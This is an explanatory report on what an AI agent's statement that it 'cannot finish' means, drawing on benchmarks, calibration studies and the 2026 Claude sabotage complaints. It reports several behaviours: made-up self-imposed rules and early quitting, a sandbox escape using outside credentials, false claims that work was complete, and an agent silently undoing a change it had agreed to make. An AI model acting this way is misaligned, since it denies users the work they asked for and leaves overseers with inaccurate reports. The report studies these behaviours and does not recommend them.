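# When a language model says it has reached its limit: what such statements mean and how far they can be trusted

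## How a model comes to propose stopping

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers now connect these models to tools, such as a file editor, a web browser or a company's database, and give them jobs that take hundreds of steps. A model that works this way is called an agent. Agents finish many of these jobs but stop partway through others, sometimes saying that the rest is too large, beyond them or better left for another session. A statement of limitation is any statement by a model that it cannot do a task, cannot finish it or should not go on with it.

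In a typical case, a programmer asks a coding agent to move three hundred files from an old software library to a new one. The agent converts ninety files, runs the tests and summarizes what it changed and what remains. It then suggests doing the rest in a follow-up session and stops, although nothing has crashed. If the agent would have failed by continuing, stopping saved some time. The stop was premature if further work would still have made progress that the programmer wanted.

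In *SkillHorizon*, a set of simulated business tasks (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to produce 81 pages of documentation. It submitted a final answer after completing 11 pages and using 172 of its 1,715 allowed tool calls. When the test software sent a neutral request for confirmation, the model submitted a second final answer without doing any more work. The task was possible, because a simple rule-based program had already completed it through the same tools. Liu and colleagues also examined failed runs that the agent itself had ended. The share of these with under a quarter of the goals complete and over half the tool allowance unused was 2.4% on the shortest tasks and 54.0% on the longest.

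An unused budget doesn't settle whether the model could have finished, since a stuck agent also leaves some behind. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol a second time on fifty of their finance tasks, inside OpenAI's own agent software, Codex, and its success rate rose from 18% to 84%. The model had therefore been failing many tasks it could do. But the second run changed the tool interface, the route to the model and the handling of long histories together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from stopping less.

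### Limits that cut a model off

Models read and write text in tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, the window has to hold the instructions, every earlier message, every tool result, the descriptions of the tools, any reasoning the model writes before it answers, and the reply in progress. Most of the newer Claude models have a window of one million tokens, and the others have 200,000. A single reply has its own, smaller limit, which is 128,000 tokens on the million-token models unless a developer sets it lower.

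When a model hits either limit, the text breaks off. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that every reply comes with a code, which the surrounding software can use to identify why the text ended. Separate codes mark replies that reached the reply limit, filled the window, were refused on safety grounds, or were ended by the model itself. A failed request, such as one that exceeds a rate limit, produces an error and no reply.

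In the case of the three hundred files, the code would indicate that the model ended the reply itself. A reply that hits a token limit stops wherever the limit falls, quite possibly in the middle of a word, and doesn't close with a list of next steps. So even without the code, a tidy summary is decent evidence that no token limit had cut the model off when it wrote the summary. The model may still have stopped because it anticipated a limit. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, calls this habit "context anxiety" in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025).

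### The loop around the model

A language model by itself only produces text. What turns it into an agent is a loop in ordinary software, which engineers often call a harness:

1. The software sends the model the task and a description of the available tools.
2. The model writes a reply, which may contain a request to use a tool.
3. If it does, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the history and sends the whole history back to the model.
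4. If it doesn't, the loop ends and control returns to the user.

Anthropic publishes a bare version of this loop in about twenty lines of code, in which any reply that is not a tool request counts as the final one. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes much the same process, which repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message for the user. Nothing in the basic loop checks whether the job is done. "All files converted", "Which version did you mean?" and "I suggest we leave the rest for later" all end it. Some harnesses add a check, like the confirmation request in *SkillHorizon*, but a model can repeat its answer when asked to confirm, as happened in the 81-page task.

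Each pass through the loop makes the history longer, so a long job will eventually fill the window. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the history with a summary so that the model can go on. In Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the model writes the summary that replaces the older turns. OpenAI offers a version that starts automatically once the history passes a set number of tokens. Compaction is routine. The 5,250 runs in *SkillHorizon* went through nearly 14,000 compactions.

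Compaction does lose information. Liu and colleagues compared steps whose required inputs were still in the model's context with steps whose inputs a summary had removed. Steps in the first group passed their first check 84.5% of the time, compared with 77.2% in the second. Retries nearly closed the gap, to 91.8% against 89.8%, because the agent could look up the missing material again. The comparison is rough, since the two groups of steps may also have differed in difficulty. For an agent with compaction, a full window means some extra work and a few more errors. When such an agent says "I am running out of room", its window can be nearly full even though it can still finish the job. The worry has some basis, because Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows, well before any limit.

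### Ending the work is an output

At every step, a model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The vocabulary includes a special marker, which OpenAI calls the stop token in its instructions for developers, and the turn ends when the software picks that marker.

A model therefore ends a job the same way it writes a line of code or requests a file. It "chooses" to stop in the limited sense that its calculation, given everything in its context window, made stopping probable. This mechanism involves no fatigue, since the four-hundredth step comes from the same parameters as the fourth, applied to a longer text. An early stop is an act of the model like any other, so we can ask what caused it and whether it was a good idea.

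Sometimes a model stops for reasons unrelated to the task. Anthropic reports that Claude occasionally returns an empty reply right after a tool result, with the code for a normal ending. This often happens when a developer inserts user text after every tool result, and the model ends its turn to fit that pattern. Anthropic advises fixing the message layout and, if that fails, sending a new message that asks the model to continue.

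*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which an agent arranges care for a patient, for instance by working out which insurer pays for a walker and then ordering it. "Finish" is one of the agent's eight tools, so every decision to stop appears in the log. Of the 1,053 runs that fell short of the required outcomes, 744 ended because the agent called "finish" with required work still open. Only 219 reached the cap of 150 actions. The prompt showed the agent how many actions it had left.

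Vasudevan and colleagues think a larger budget is unlikely to help the models that stop early, and one of their experiments suggests why. We therefore can't assume that continuing would have rescued those 744 runs. All of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before the cap. When the experimenters gave the model a verified route through each case, the share of runs in which it reached every outcome and broke no rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5%. The model could do the work, but on its own it often couldn't find out what needed to be done, so more actions might only have led to more aimless searching.

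Stopping early and admitting a limit are also separate behaviours. Of the 717 closing summaries in *BABA-Bench* that clearly claimed the case was complete, 233 came from runs that had not reached all the required outcomes.

### What training rewards

If stopping is an output, reinforcement learning can make it more or less likely. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring program gives each attempt a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that the outputs in high-scoring attempts become more probable. The marker that ends the turn is one of the outputs whose probability changes. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard goal for agents, which is to find a policy that maximises expected total reward while completing the task within a finite number of steps. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability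 to each action given what the agent has observed so far.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a finished task and 0 for anything else. Giving up then never increases the expected reward, because an abandoned task always gets 0, while continuing has some chance, however small, of getting 1.

A length penalty changes this. It is a deduction from the training reward that grows with the number of tokens or steps used, and its appeal to a developer is plain enough, since long outputs cost money and keep users waiting. In its simplest form:

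reward = success − λ × steps

Here success is 1 or 0, and λ (lambda) is the penalty for each step. If λ = 0.002 and an agent has 300 steps still to go, continuing lowers its reward by 0.6 whether or not the attempt succeeds, so continuing raises the expected reward only if the chance of success is above 60%. An agent with an even chance would get 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 on average from continuing and 0 from stopping immediately. Training on this reward therefore pushes it to abandon a task that it would finish half the time. The user may be quite happy to pay for 300 more steps and would see the stop as premature, even though it was correct by the measure the model was trained on.

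This arithmetic shows that a length penalty is enough to produce early stopping, but it does not show whether one did so in any particular model.

### Calibration and discrimination

Stopping can also come too late. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) say in *Doomed from the Start* that agents waste computation on runs that are already bound to fail. They found that a simple statistical test on a model's internal activity could predict eventual failure from the first round of interaction. *BAGEN* (2026), a study of whether agents are aware of their budgets, distinguishes a false abort, which stops a run that would have succeeded, from a false continue, which prolongs a run that ends in failure.

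How often an agent makes each error depends on how well it estimates its own chances of success, and an estimate can be good in two different ways. Calibration means that stated probabilities of success match actual success rates. A well-calibrated model completes about 30% of the tasks to which it gives a 30% chance. Discrimination means that the model gives higher probabilities to the tasks it will complete than to the tasks it will fail.

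In an invented example, a model states its chance of success on ten tasks and then has to attempt all ten, with no option to give up.

| Task | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance | 50% | 45% | 40% | 35% | 30% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Result | done | done | done | done | done | failed | done | failed | failed | failed |

The model's estimates of its chances of success were badly calibrated. They averaged 27.5% and never went above 50%, but it completed 60% of the tasks.

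The discrimination is excellent. We can measure it by pairing each of the six completed tasks with each of the four failed ones and counting the pairs in which the completed task had the higher stated chance. That holds for 23 of the 24 pairs. In the remaining pair, the model completed G but had given it a lower chance than F, which it failed. Researchers usually report this fraction, here about 0.96, as the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

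If the model stops whenever it estimates its chance of success at below 50%, it abandons nine tasks, five of which it would have completed. Someone who knew the model's record could do much better without changing the model, by telling it to continue whenever its estimate is 30% or more. The model would then continue with five tasks, all of which succeed, and abandon only one that it would have completed, G.

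A second model that states 60% for every task and gets the same results has an average that is exactly right, but its estimates are useless for deciding which tasks to drop, because any cut-off keeps all ten or none. An outsider who has a model's track record can correct poor calibration by moving the cut-off, but can't correct poor discrimination, because the estimates lack the information needed to tell the tasks apart. Similarly, if an agent writes "this is too large for me" instead of giving a number, the remark is informative only if it appears more often on tasks the agent would fail than on those it would finish.

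## What "I cannot finish this" can mean

Suppose the agent that converted ninety of the three hundred files had explained why it left the rest by saying "I cannot finish this." It could have been referring to any of four kinds of limit, and the programmer would have to respond differently to each.

The model may lack the ability to finish, so that it would get the remaining conversions wrong however long it worked on them. Strictly, a capacity limit is a bound on what a model can achieve on a task with a fair budget, the tools it needs and repeated attempts. A fair budget has to be limited, because a weak model given a million attempts may succeed by luck. The right limit depends on the case, but a sensible standard is what a user would pay for.

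The limit may instead be a budget of tokens, steps, money or time. People abandon work for this reason too. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) mentions a 2003 calculation about black holes in very small theoretical universes that was too laborious to finish. Anthropic says that its Claude Fable 5.2 has now completed it, largely on its own. A physicist who said in 2003 that they couldn't finish the calculation may well have known how to do it.

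An agent can also lack the means or permission to finish. For example, it might not have write access to one of the folders, or a company rule might forbid changes to the billing code.

Finally, the model may be able and allowed to do the work but tend to decline it or stop early. "Willingness" is shorthand for this tendency, used in the same limited sense as saying a model "chooses" to stop. It covers refusals that training has made likely, a habit of keeping answers short, and rules the model wrote for itself earlier in the task.

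| Limit | What "I cannot finish this" would mean | What would get the files converted |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | I would get the rest wrong however long I worked | A stronger model, or help with the hard part |
| Budget | My tokens or my time will run out first | More budget, or a shorter method |
| Means or permission | I can't, or may not, write to that folder | Access, or a change of rule |
| Willingness | I could go on, but I am stopping here | A different instruction, or different training |

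The right-hand column is also a rough test. If write access gets the files converted, ability was not what held the agent back.

A permission limit reveals little about ability, as two Anthropic products show. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model. In Fable, separate filtering programs block most biology research and requests for high-risk security work, such as writing code that exploits a vulnerability. An older Claude model then answers instead. Mythos has looser safeguards, and it rediscovered 89.6% of the 1,829 published software vulnerabilities in a test by Anthropic. A security researcher blocked by Fable's filters learns nothing from the block about what the shared model can do. If the older model then says the problem is too hard, its statement applies only to its own abilities.

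The number of refusals can also change when ability doesn't. Help Net Security reports that, by Anthropic's early count, about 55% fewer requests were blocked with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Anyone who tracked how often Fable "can't" help would see a large improvement, but it would come from changes to the filters.

More frequent statements of limitation can be a good sign. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios. Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic calls its most capable model for security engineering, did so in 3.1%. A model that stays inside the sandbox has to leave most of these tasks undone. "I can't do this from here" is then a correct report of a permission limit,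 and a less restrained model would make that report less often.

### Before, during and after the attempt

The same words also carry different information at different points in a job.

If a model says "This is beyond me" before starting a task, the statement is a forecast. The model hasn't yet looked at the files, so the forecast is based only on the task description and on what the model learned in training about similar tasks and about itself.

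Midway through a task, the model has more evidence about whether it can finish, because its context window now contains the code it has read and the errors it has made. But the length of that context may itself make the model more likely to stop, regardless of the work that remains. A statement at this point that it cannot finish could reflect real difficulties with the next file or just the length of the context.

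After a failed attempt, "I could not do it" describes what happened, but one failure rarely justifies the stronger claim "I cannot do it." A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt fails the first time in 70% of cases, but its chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Attempts in the same conversation are not independent, because the failed attempt stays in the model's context and may lead it to repeat the same approach.

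Statements a model makes after a failure are even less reliable when a user has asked for them. El Observador's *Anthropic niega que Claude "sabotee" trabajos* quotes Drew Breunig, the founder of a software company, who argues that asking a model about its own conduct proves nothing. He says a user who confronts a model after a disappointing session will generally get an apology, whether or not the model made poor choices. The apology is then a response to the complaint, so it isn't separate evidence about the work.

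### A puzzle with a known length

In most tasks nobody knows how much work is left, so it is hard to check whether a model was right to say that a task was too long. The Tower of Hanoi is an exception. It has three pegs and a stack of n disks of different sizes on the first peg. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, then the largest disk to its destination, then the n − 1 disks on top of it. The number of moves, M(n), is therefore 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1. This gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1, and no shorter solution exists.

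Suppose a model has to write out every move, each move takes 10 tokens, and a single reply can hold 128,000 tokens, as on the larger Claude models.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Fits in one reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | yes |
| 14 | 16,383 | 163,830 | no |

If the model says "this is too long to write out", the statement is false at 13 disks and true at 14, though the wording is the same in both cases. This assumes 10 tokens a move, but the boundary stays between 13 and 14 disks for any figure from about 8 to 15. Because the correct answer is known in advance, the puzzle is also useful for studying context anxiety.

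Even at 14 disks the limit applies only to one way of answering. This short program, in the language Python, prints all 16,383 moves:

```
def move(n, start, spare, end):
    if n > 0:
        move(n - 1, start, end, spare)
        print(start, "to", end)
        move(n - 1, spare, start, end)

move(14, "A", "B", "C")
```

A model can write this program in well under 200 tokens. If it has a tool for running code, it can save the complete list to a file. If not, the user can run the program. So it is false for the model to say "I cannot give you the moves", even when it cannot write them out in its reply. If it says only that the moves won't fit in the reply, it has reported a real budget limit but left the user without something it could have provided.

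Having enough room doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each move right, independently of the others. The chance of a flawless list is then 0.999 raised to the number of moves, which is 77% for 8 disks, 36% for 10, under 2% for 12, and about 0.03% for 13. If this model declined to list the moves for 13 disks because the list was too long, its reason would be false, but it would almost certainly have failed if it had tried.

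### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

This arithmetic was at the centre of a public argument about reasoning models. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested such models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. They made the puzzles harder step by step and used a simulator to check every move. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. Putting the solution method into the prompt didn't prevent the collapse. The researchers took the results as evidence of a fundamental limit on how these models reason, which this report calls a limit of ability.

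Alex Lawsen soon replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author. He argued that the Hanoi results reflected limits on output. His evidence included another person's rerun of the experiment, in which a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. Apple's scoring would have counted such an answer as a failure to solve the puzzle. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they managed it in under 5,000 tokens. (He added that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the Apple study had no solution.)

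The reply was right about the largest towers. In Apple's experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a budget of 64,000 tokens, which at 10 tokens a move is enough for a 12-disk solution but not a 13-disk one. A score of zero at 15 disks is therefore not evidence about reasoning, since no model could have produced the complete list of moves within that budget.

But the collapse came earlier, at around ten disks, where the list needs only about 10,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues reported that Claude's first wrong move with ten disks often came at around move 100, after roughly 1,000 tokens of the list. An output limit can cut a list short, but it can't cause a wrong move so early. Lawsen had put the ceiling at seven or eight disks, but his formula assumed that the model writes out the whole sequence again at every step, which the task didn't require. He later said that he had meant the piece as a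 joke and that it contained mistakes.

The failures at ten disks look like a limit of ability, though perhaps a less dramatic one than the title of the Apple paper suggests. As the calculation with 99.9% accuracy shows, a small, constant rate of slips is enough to make long answers fail almost every time, even without a sudden breakdown of reasoning. The programs that Lawsen collected don't settle this, because writing a well-known textbook program is a different skill from carrying out a thousand steps by hand without a slip. Which skill matters depends on what the user wants, and the program is enough for someone who only needs the moves.

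Willingness may have played a part too. Shojaee and colleagues found that as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models' accuracy collapsed, the models began to use fewer tokens on reasoning, although they had plenty left. Also, the stated reason for stopping in Lawsen's example is brevity, not a lack of room. Lawsen read the statement as a sign that models recognise when they are near a limit, but a habit of sparing readers long lists would produce the same words.

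These models are now several generations old, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. A test that records only "solved" and "not solved" groups together wrong moves, lists too long to fit, and lists the model chose not to finish. Both sides of the argument explained the total with a single cause, a mistake that is still easy to make.

### Claude and machine-learning research

In the Hanoi case, anyone can calculate where the budget runs out. The limits are much harder to tell apart when the developer may have set some of them deliberately, as in the 2026 arguments over Claude's help with machine-learning research.

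On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. Willison (2026), in *10th June 2026*, highlighted a passage about requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building training systems or designing the chips the models run on. Anthropic had limited Claude's effectiveness on these requests. It explained that recent models could speed up their own development and that using Claude to build competing models already broke its terms of service.

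People were angry that Anthropic concealed some of Fable's limits. When Fable restricted a request about biology or cybersecurity, it openly passed the user to a less powerful model. But *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) explained that users asking about building AI could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Anthropic expected this to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the methods that the card listed. Prompt modification changes the instructions that reach the model, steering vectors push its internal activity in a chosen direction, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains it with little computation by adjusting a small set of parameters.

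Anthropic announced the restriction publicly but hid it from users when it affected them. It reversed course within days. A changelog dated June 11 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes changes to the description of these safeguards, and the revised version describes one that hands the request to an Opus model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable now either refuses such a request or passes it on, and notifies the user in both cases. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, also reported the promise to notify users. Anthropic apologised and said it had made the wrong tradeoff.

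The June restriction was a permission limit that looked like an ability limit from the outside. If Fable 5 had told a user "this is the best I can do", the sentence might have been true of the weakened system but not of the underlying model. The model needn't have been lying. A steering vector acts on the model's internal activity and doesn't appear in its input text, so the model may have had no evidence that anyone had weakened it.

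The argument started again in late November, when Pietro Schirano, a startup founder, claimed that Claude models try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". He was so frustrated that he built an add-on to send such work to rival models. Other users reported similar experiences, and many suspected that Anthropic was holding back potential competitors. Edwin Wee Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, responded with several claims about different limits.

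He denied that Anthropic weakens answers about AI research "at serving time", meaning while the model is responding to users. That would be a hidden permission limit like the one in June. Outsiders can do little to check his denial. The June episode is a reason for caution, although Anthropic's own system card revealed that restriction.

Arbus also said that the company had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training, such as kernel work (writing the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips). He said this left the model roughly as capable in this area as the earlier Opus 5.5. This points to a limit of ability that the developer created on purpose. If Fable 5.2 says it can't make a kernel any faster, it may be right, and no change of instructions will help. His description leaves open whether training removed the skill or only made the model less likely to use it.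 In the second case, further training could restore the skill, but an ordinary user couldn't do that and would see the same failures either way.

He attributed some of the other complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made for itself during a long task. According to El Observador, he added that this isn't specific to AI research and also appears in models without the changes in training. Overcaution is a limit of willingness. It can look like a limit of permission because the model is following a rule, but no one with the authority to set that rule did so.

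The clearest example is a complaint from Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating service. He said that Claude had quietly added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ. If his description is accurate, Pearl writes, the agent seemingly agreed to add the race policy, removed it and did not report the removal. Lack of skill does not explain that well. Whatever one thinks of the product, the agent should have told him that it would not do the work. Because it did not, a tally of what models say about their limits would not include this case.

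Arbus suggested that users ask Claude to review and remove the rules it has made for itself. This also tests his explanation. If Claude completes the research once the rules are gone, the obstacle was willingness, but if it still produces slow kernels, the obstacle was probably something else. Schirano's report that Claude admits "it was a mistake" when challenged is much weaker evidence, for the reason Breunig gave.

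*Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's own system card, Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. This is a journalist's summary of the card, and the percentage means little without details of the tests that produced it. A model might quit because it judged the experiments too hard, lacked the necessary hardware, expected its budget to run out, or had been trained in a way that made it quick to stop. If some of the tests had no achievable solution, quitting was the right thing to do in those cases.

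The 63% figure describes how often the model stopped. To learn what it could have done, we would need to know the instructions and the budget, how other models behaved on the same tests, and above all what happened when someone made the model run the experiment. The figure also may not apply to everyday use. Help Net Security notes that, compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

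Agents can also stop early on research without any such restriction. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), by Peter Kirgis, Andrew Schwartz, Stephan Rabanser and others, describes an experiment in which agents had six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which came out before Fable 5 and its hidden safeguard. They gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day. The two runs spent $1,130 and $1,235 of a $3,000 budget, although the agents could see their spending and had instructions to use the money. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.

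The original papers' authors reviewed the results of the two projects and rejected both. We can rule out budget as the cause. The study's researchers blame poor judgement, which is an ability, and describe agents that dropped promising ideas after trying them on low-quality or synthetic data. Still, the study covers only two projects, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. It also doesn't show whether the abandoned ideas would have worked, because the agents never tested them properly.

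This evidence doesn't support a single explanation for the November complaints. Anthropic's account of its training supports a limit on Fable 5.2's ability to do kernel work. Kozloski's case, if he describes it correctly, supports a limit on willingness. The hidden permission limit is well documented for June, but nothing comparable has emerged for November. All three limits could be at work in different sessions, and users would describe each as Claude failing to do the job.

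### The inference to test

People who read "I cannot finish this" tend to go straight from the sentence to the belief that the model would have failed. That belief depends on an argument with three steps:

- (a) The statement expresses a judgement about ability.
- (b) That judgement tracks ability.
- (c) So the model would fail if it continued.

In step (a), a judgement is an internal estimate of the chance of success that influences what the model writes. Ruan and colleagues were able to predict failure from a model's internal activity, which suggests that models contain information of this kind. It doesn't show that the information shapes what they say, since researchers may be able to read a signal that has no effect on the words. Step (a) is false if the sentence comes from a budget, a filter, a habit of brevity or a rule the model made up, or if the model is only imitating the notes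 programmers write at the end of a day's work.

Step (b) requires good discrimination. Poor calibration matters less, because someone who knows the model's record can correct for it.

Even when (a) and (b) both hold, (c) follows only with some probability, because a judgement can track ability well across a thousand tasks and still be wrong about a particular one. It also matters what "continue" means. An agent whose history is full of failed attempts might fail if it carried on from there but succeed from a fresh start. In that case (c) is true, but the model hasn't reached a capacity limit.

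A model can also be right that it will fail but give a bad reason. The model with 99.9% accuracy that calls a 13-disk list too long is wrong about the length, but it would fail anyway. So a model's failure after saying "I cannot" is not enough to show that it knew it would fail.

Much of the public argument about such statements is over whether models are honest, which is a separate question from whether they are accurate. A statement is sincere if it matches the model's own estimate and accurate if it matches the facts. A model that miscounts the moves and reports that 13 disks won't fit is sincere but wrong. A model that puts its chances of success at 90% but writes "this is too hard" to end a long job is insincere, though if its estimate is right, it would have failed about one time in ten.

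Training a model to be more honest brings its words closer to its estimates, which helps with step (a). It does nothing for step (b), because a model can faithfully report an estimate that is wrong. When Arbus says that Anthropic has not trained Claude to sabotage work, he is answering a question about intent. A user with a half-finished experiment also needs to know whether Claude could have finished it, and Claude could be sincere and still get that wrong.

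## Whether models can predict their own success

A model's judgment of its own ability is easiest to check when the model gives a number, because experimenters can compare the number with the results. In an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate "P(IK)", the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. The models did this well on the kinds of question they had trained on. The ability partly carried over to new kinds, but there the probabilities they gave no longer matched how often they were right.

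An agent's task is longer than a quiz question and can go wrong at any step. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested how well models forecast their own success on short programming tasks, on ones where failure costs money, and on long ones where the model could revise its forecast as it worked.

### Short tasks

The short tasks were 1,140 Python problems from a public collection called BigCodeBench. After a warning that a wrong "yes" could lead to "a very costly mistake", each model estimated its chance of solving the problem as a percentage. It wrote the code in a separate session. Barkan and colleagues switched off the hidden reasoning that some models do before they reply, so that a model couldn't solve the problem before making its prediction.

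All the models, from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, predicted they would solve more problems than they did. Most still discriminated better than chance between the problems they could solve and the ones they couldn't. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in general ability, and discrimination seemed to improve as well. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. However, most Claude models discriminated worse than several of the Llama and GPT models. The newest Claude model in the study was Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the study doesn't show whether the trend continued in later models.

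### When a wrong guess costs money

In the second setting, the model worked as a contractor and received nine offers in sequence, each to solve one programming problem. If it accepted, it earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. Declining cost nothing. The researchers chose the problems so that each offer had a 50% chance of being one the model could solve. On average, a model that accepted every offer would earn nothing, and one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents an offer. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined, with all the earlier offers and results in its context. There were 512 such sequences.

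Some models changed a great deal after failing, while others hardly changed. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many contracts and made roughly no profit. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than any Sonnet model. Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, even when its context showed that it had failed half the time.

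The models that made the extra profit did so by declining contracts more often. They became only slightly better at telling which contracts they could complete. A model can earn more from the same ranking of contracts by moving its cut-off. Suppose a model can complete 50 of 100 contracts, and 35 of those are among the 50 it rates highest. If each success earns $1 and each failure loses $1, accepting all 100 earns 50 − 50 = $0, while accepting only the top 50 earns 35 − 15 = $20.

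The instructions told the model that if it had accepted a contract and failed, it had been overconfident and should be more judicious in future. Some of the change may therefore come from Sonnet 3.5 following this advice more closely than GPT-4.1 did, rather than from learning.

### Sensible decisions based on bad estimates

When a model accepts work it can't do, it may have misjudged its chance of success or used its estimate badly. Barkan and colleagues tried to distinguish these two faults. For each level of profit a model had reached, they looked for the cut-off in its stated chance of success that best divided the contracts it accepted from those it declined. In nearly all its decisions, the model accepted contracts above the cut-off and declined those below it.

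The cut-offs also show how a model trades gains against losses. At the cut-off, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so both must be worth the same to it:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here w is the profit so far, u(w) is how much the agent values that profit, and p is the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 70% when the profit is zero. The scale of u is arbitrary, so we can set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. Then 0.7 + 0.3 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is about −2.3. This agent acts as if losing a dollar were more than twice as bad as winning one is good. An agent that weighed the two equally would have a cut-off of 50%.

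All the models leaned towards caution in this way, which helps to explain why a small fall in stated confidence could produce a large fall in accepted contracts. The paper concludes that the decisions were approximately rational given the estimates, but that the estimates were too high. For example, a model with a 70% cut-off makes a bad decision by its own standard if it accepts a contract after estimating an 80% chance of success when the true chance is 50%.

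But the evidence for rationality is weaker than it looks. The paper's check that each model values more money above less adds no evidence, because the equation guarantees that result. Rearranged, it makes the value of the next dollar equal to (1 − p)/p times the value of the previous one, which is positive for any cut-off between 0 and 100%. The evidence therefore depends on how consistently the models kept to their cut-offs. The format may have helped them do so, because the model wrote its estimate and then its decision on one line, and "no" would be an odd word to write after "80%". An agent that proposes to stop in the middle of a job usually hasn't just written down a percentage, so the experiment doesn't establish that its proposal is based on an estimate.

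*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) measured what 16 models knew about their strengths separately from what they did. The models often went ahead on their own in subjects where they were weak, and showing them their own scores made no significant difference. The paper deserves little weight because it is a single-author preprint that gives its headline effect as 62% in one place and 76% in another. But it does suggest that the close fit between estimates and decisions may depend on asking for both at once.

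### What happens as the work goes on

Barkan and colleagues expected forecasts to improve as the model learned more about the task. In their third experiment, agents tried to fix 499 real problems in existing software, taken from SWE-bench Verified. Each agent had 70 tool calls, which was nearly always enough, and had to estimate its chance of success after every call.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident. Over the early steps, the Sonnet models got better at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail, but they later became worse at this than they had been at the start. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve, and then their confidence on the others slowly caught up. Most of the OpenAI models got better at telling the two kinds of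 task apart as they worked. Models that reason before replying did no better than the rest.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models on 100 harder tasks from a related collection, SWE-bench Pro. The estimates came from a second agent that ran on the same model as the agent doing the work and could read files but not change them or run code. The experiment therefore measures how a model judges work by a copy of itself, which is close to self-assessment but not quite the same.

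The table shows the average estimated chance of success at each stage, with the AUROC in brackets (0.5 is chance).

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
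| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the work, looking for bugs first | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

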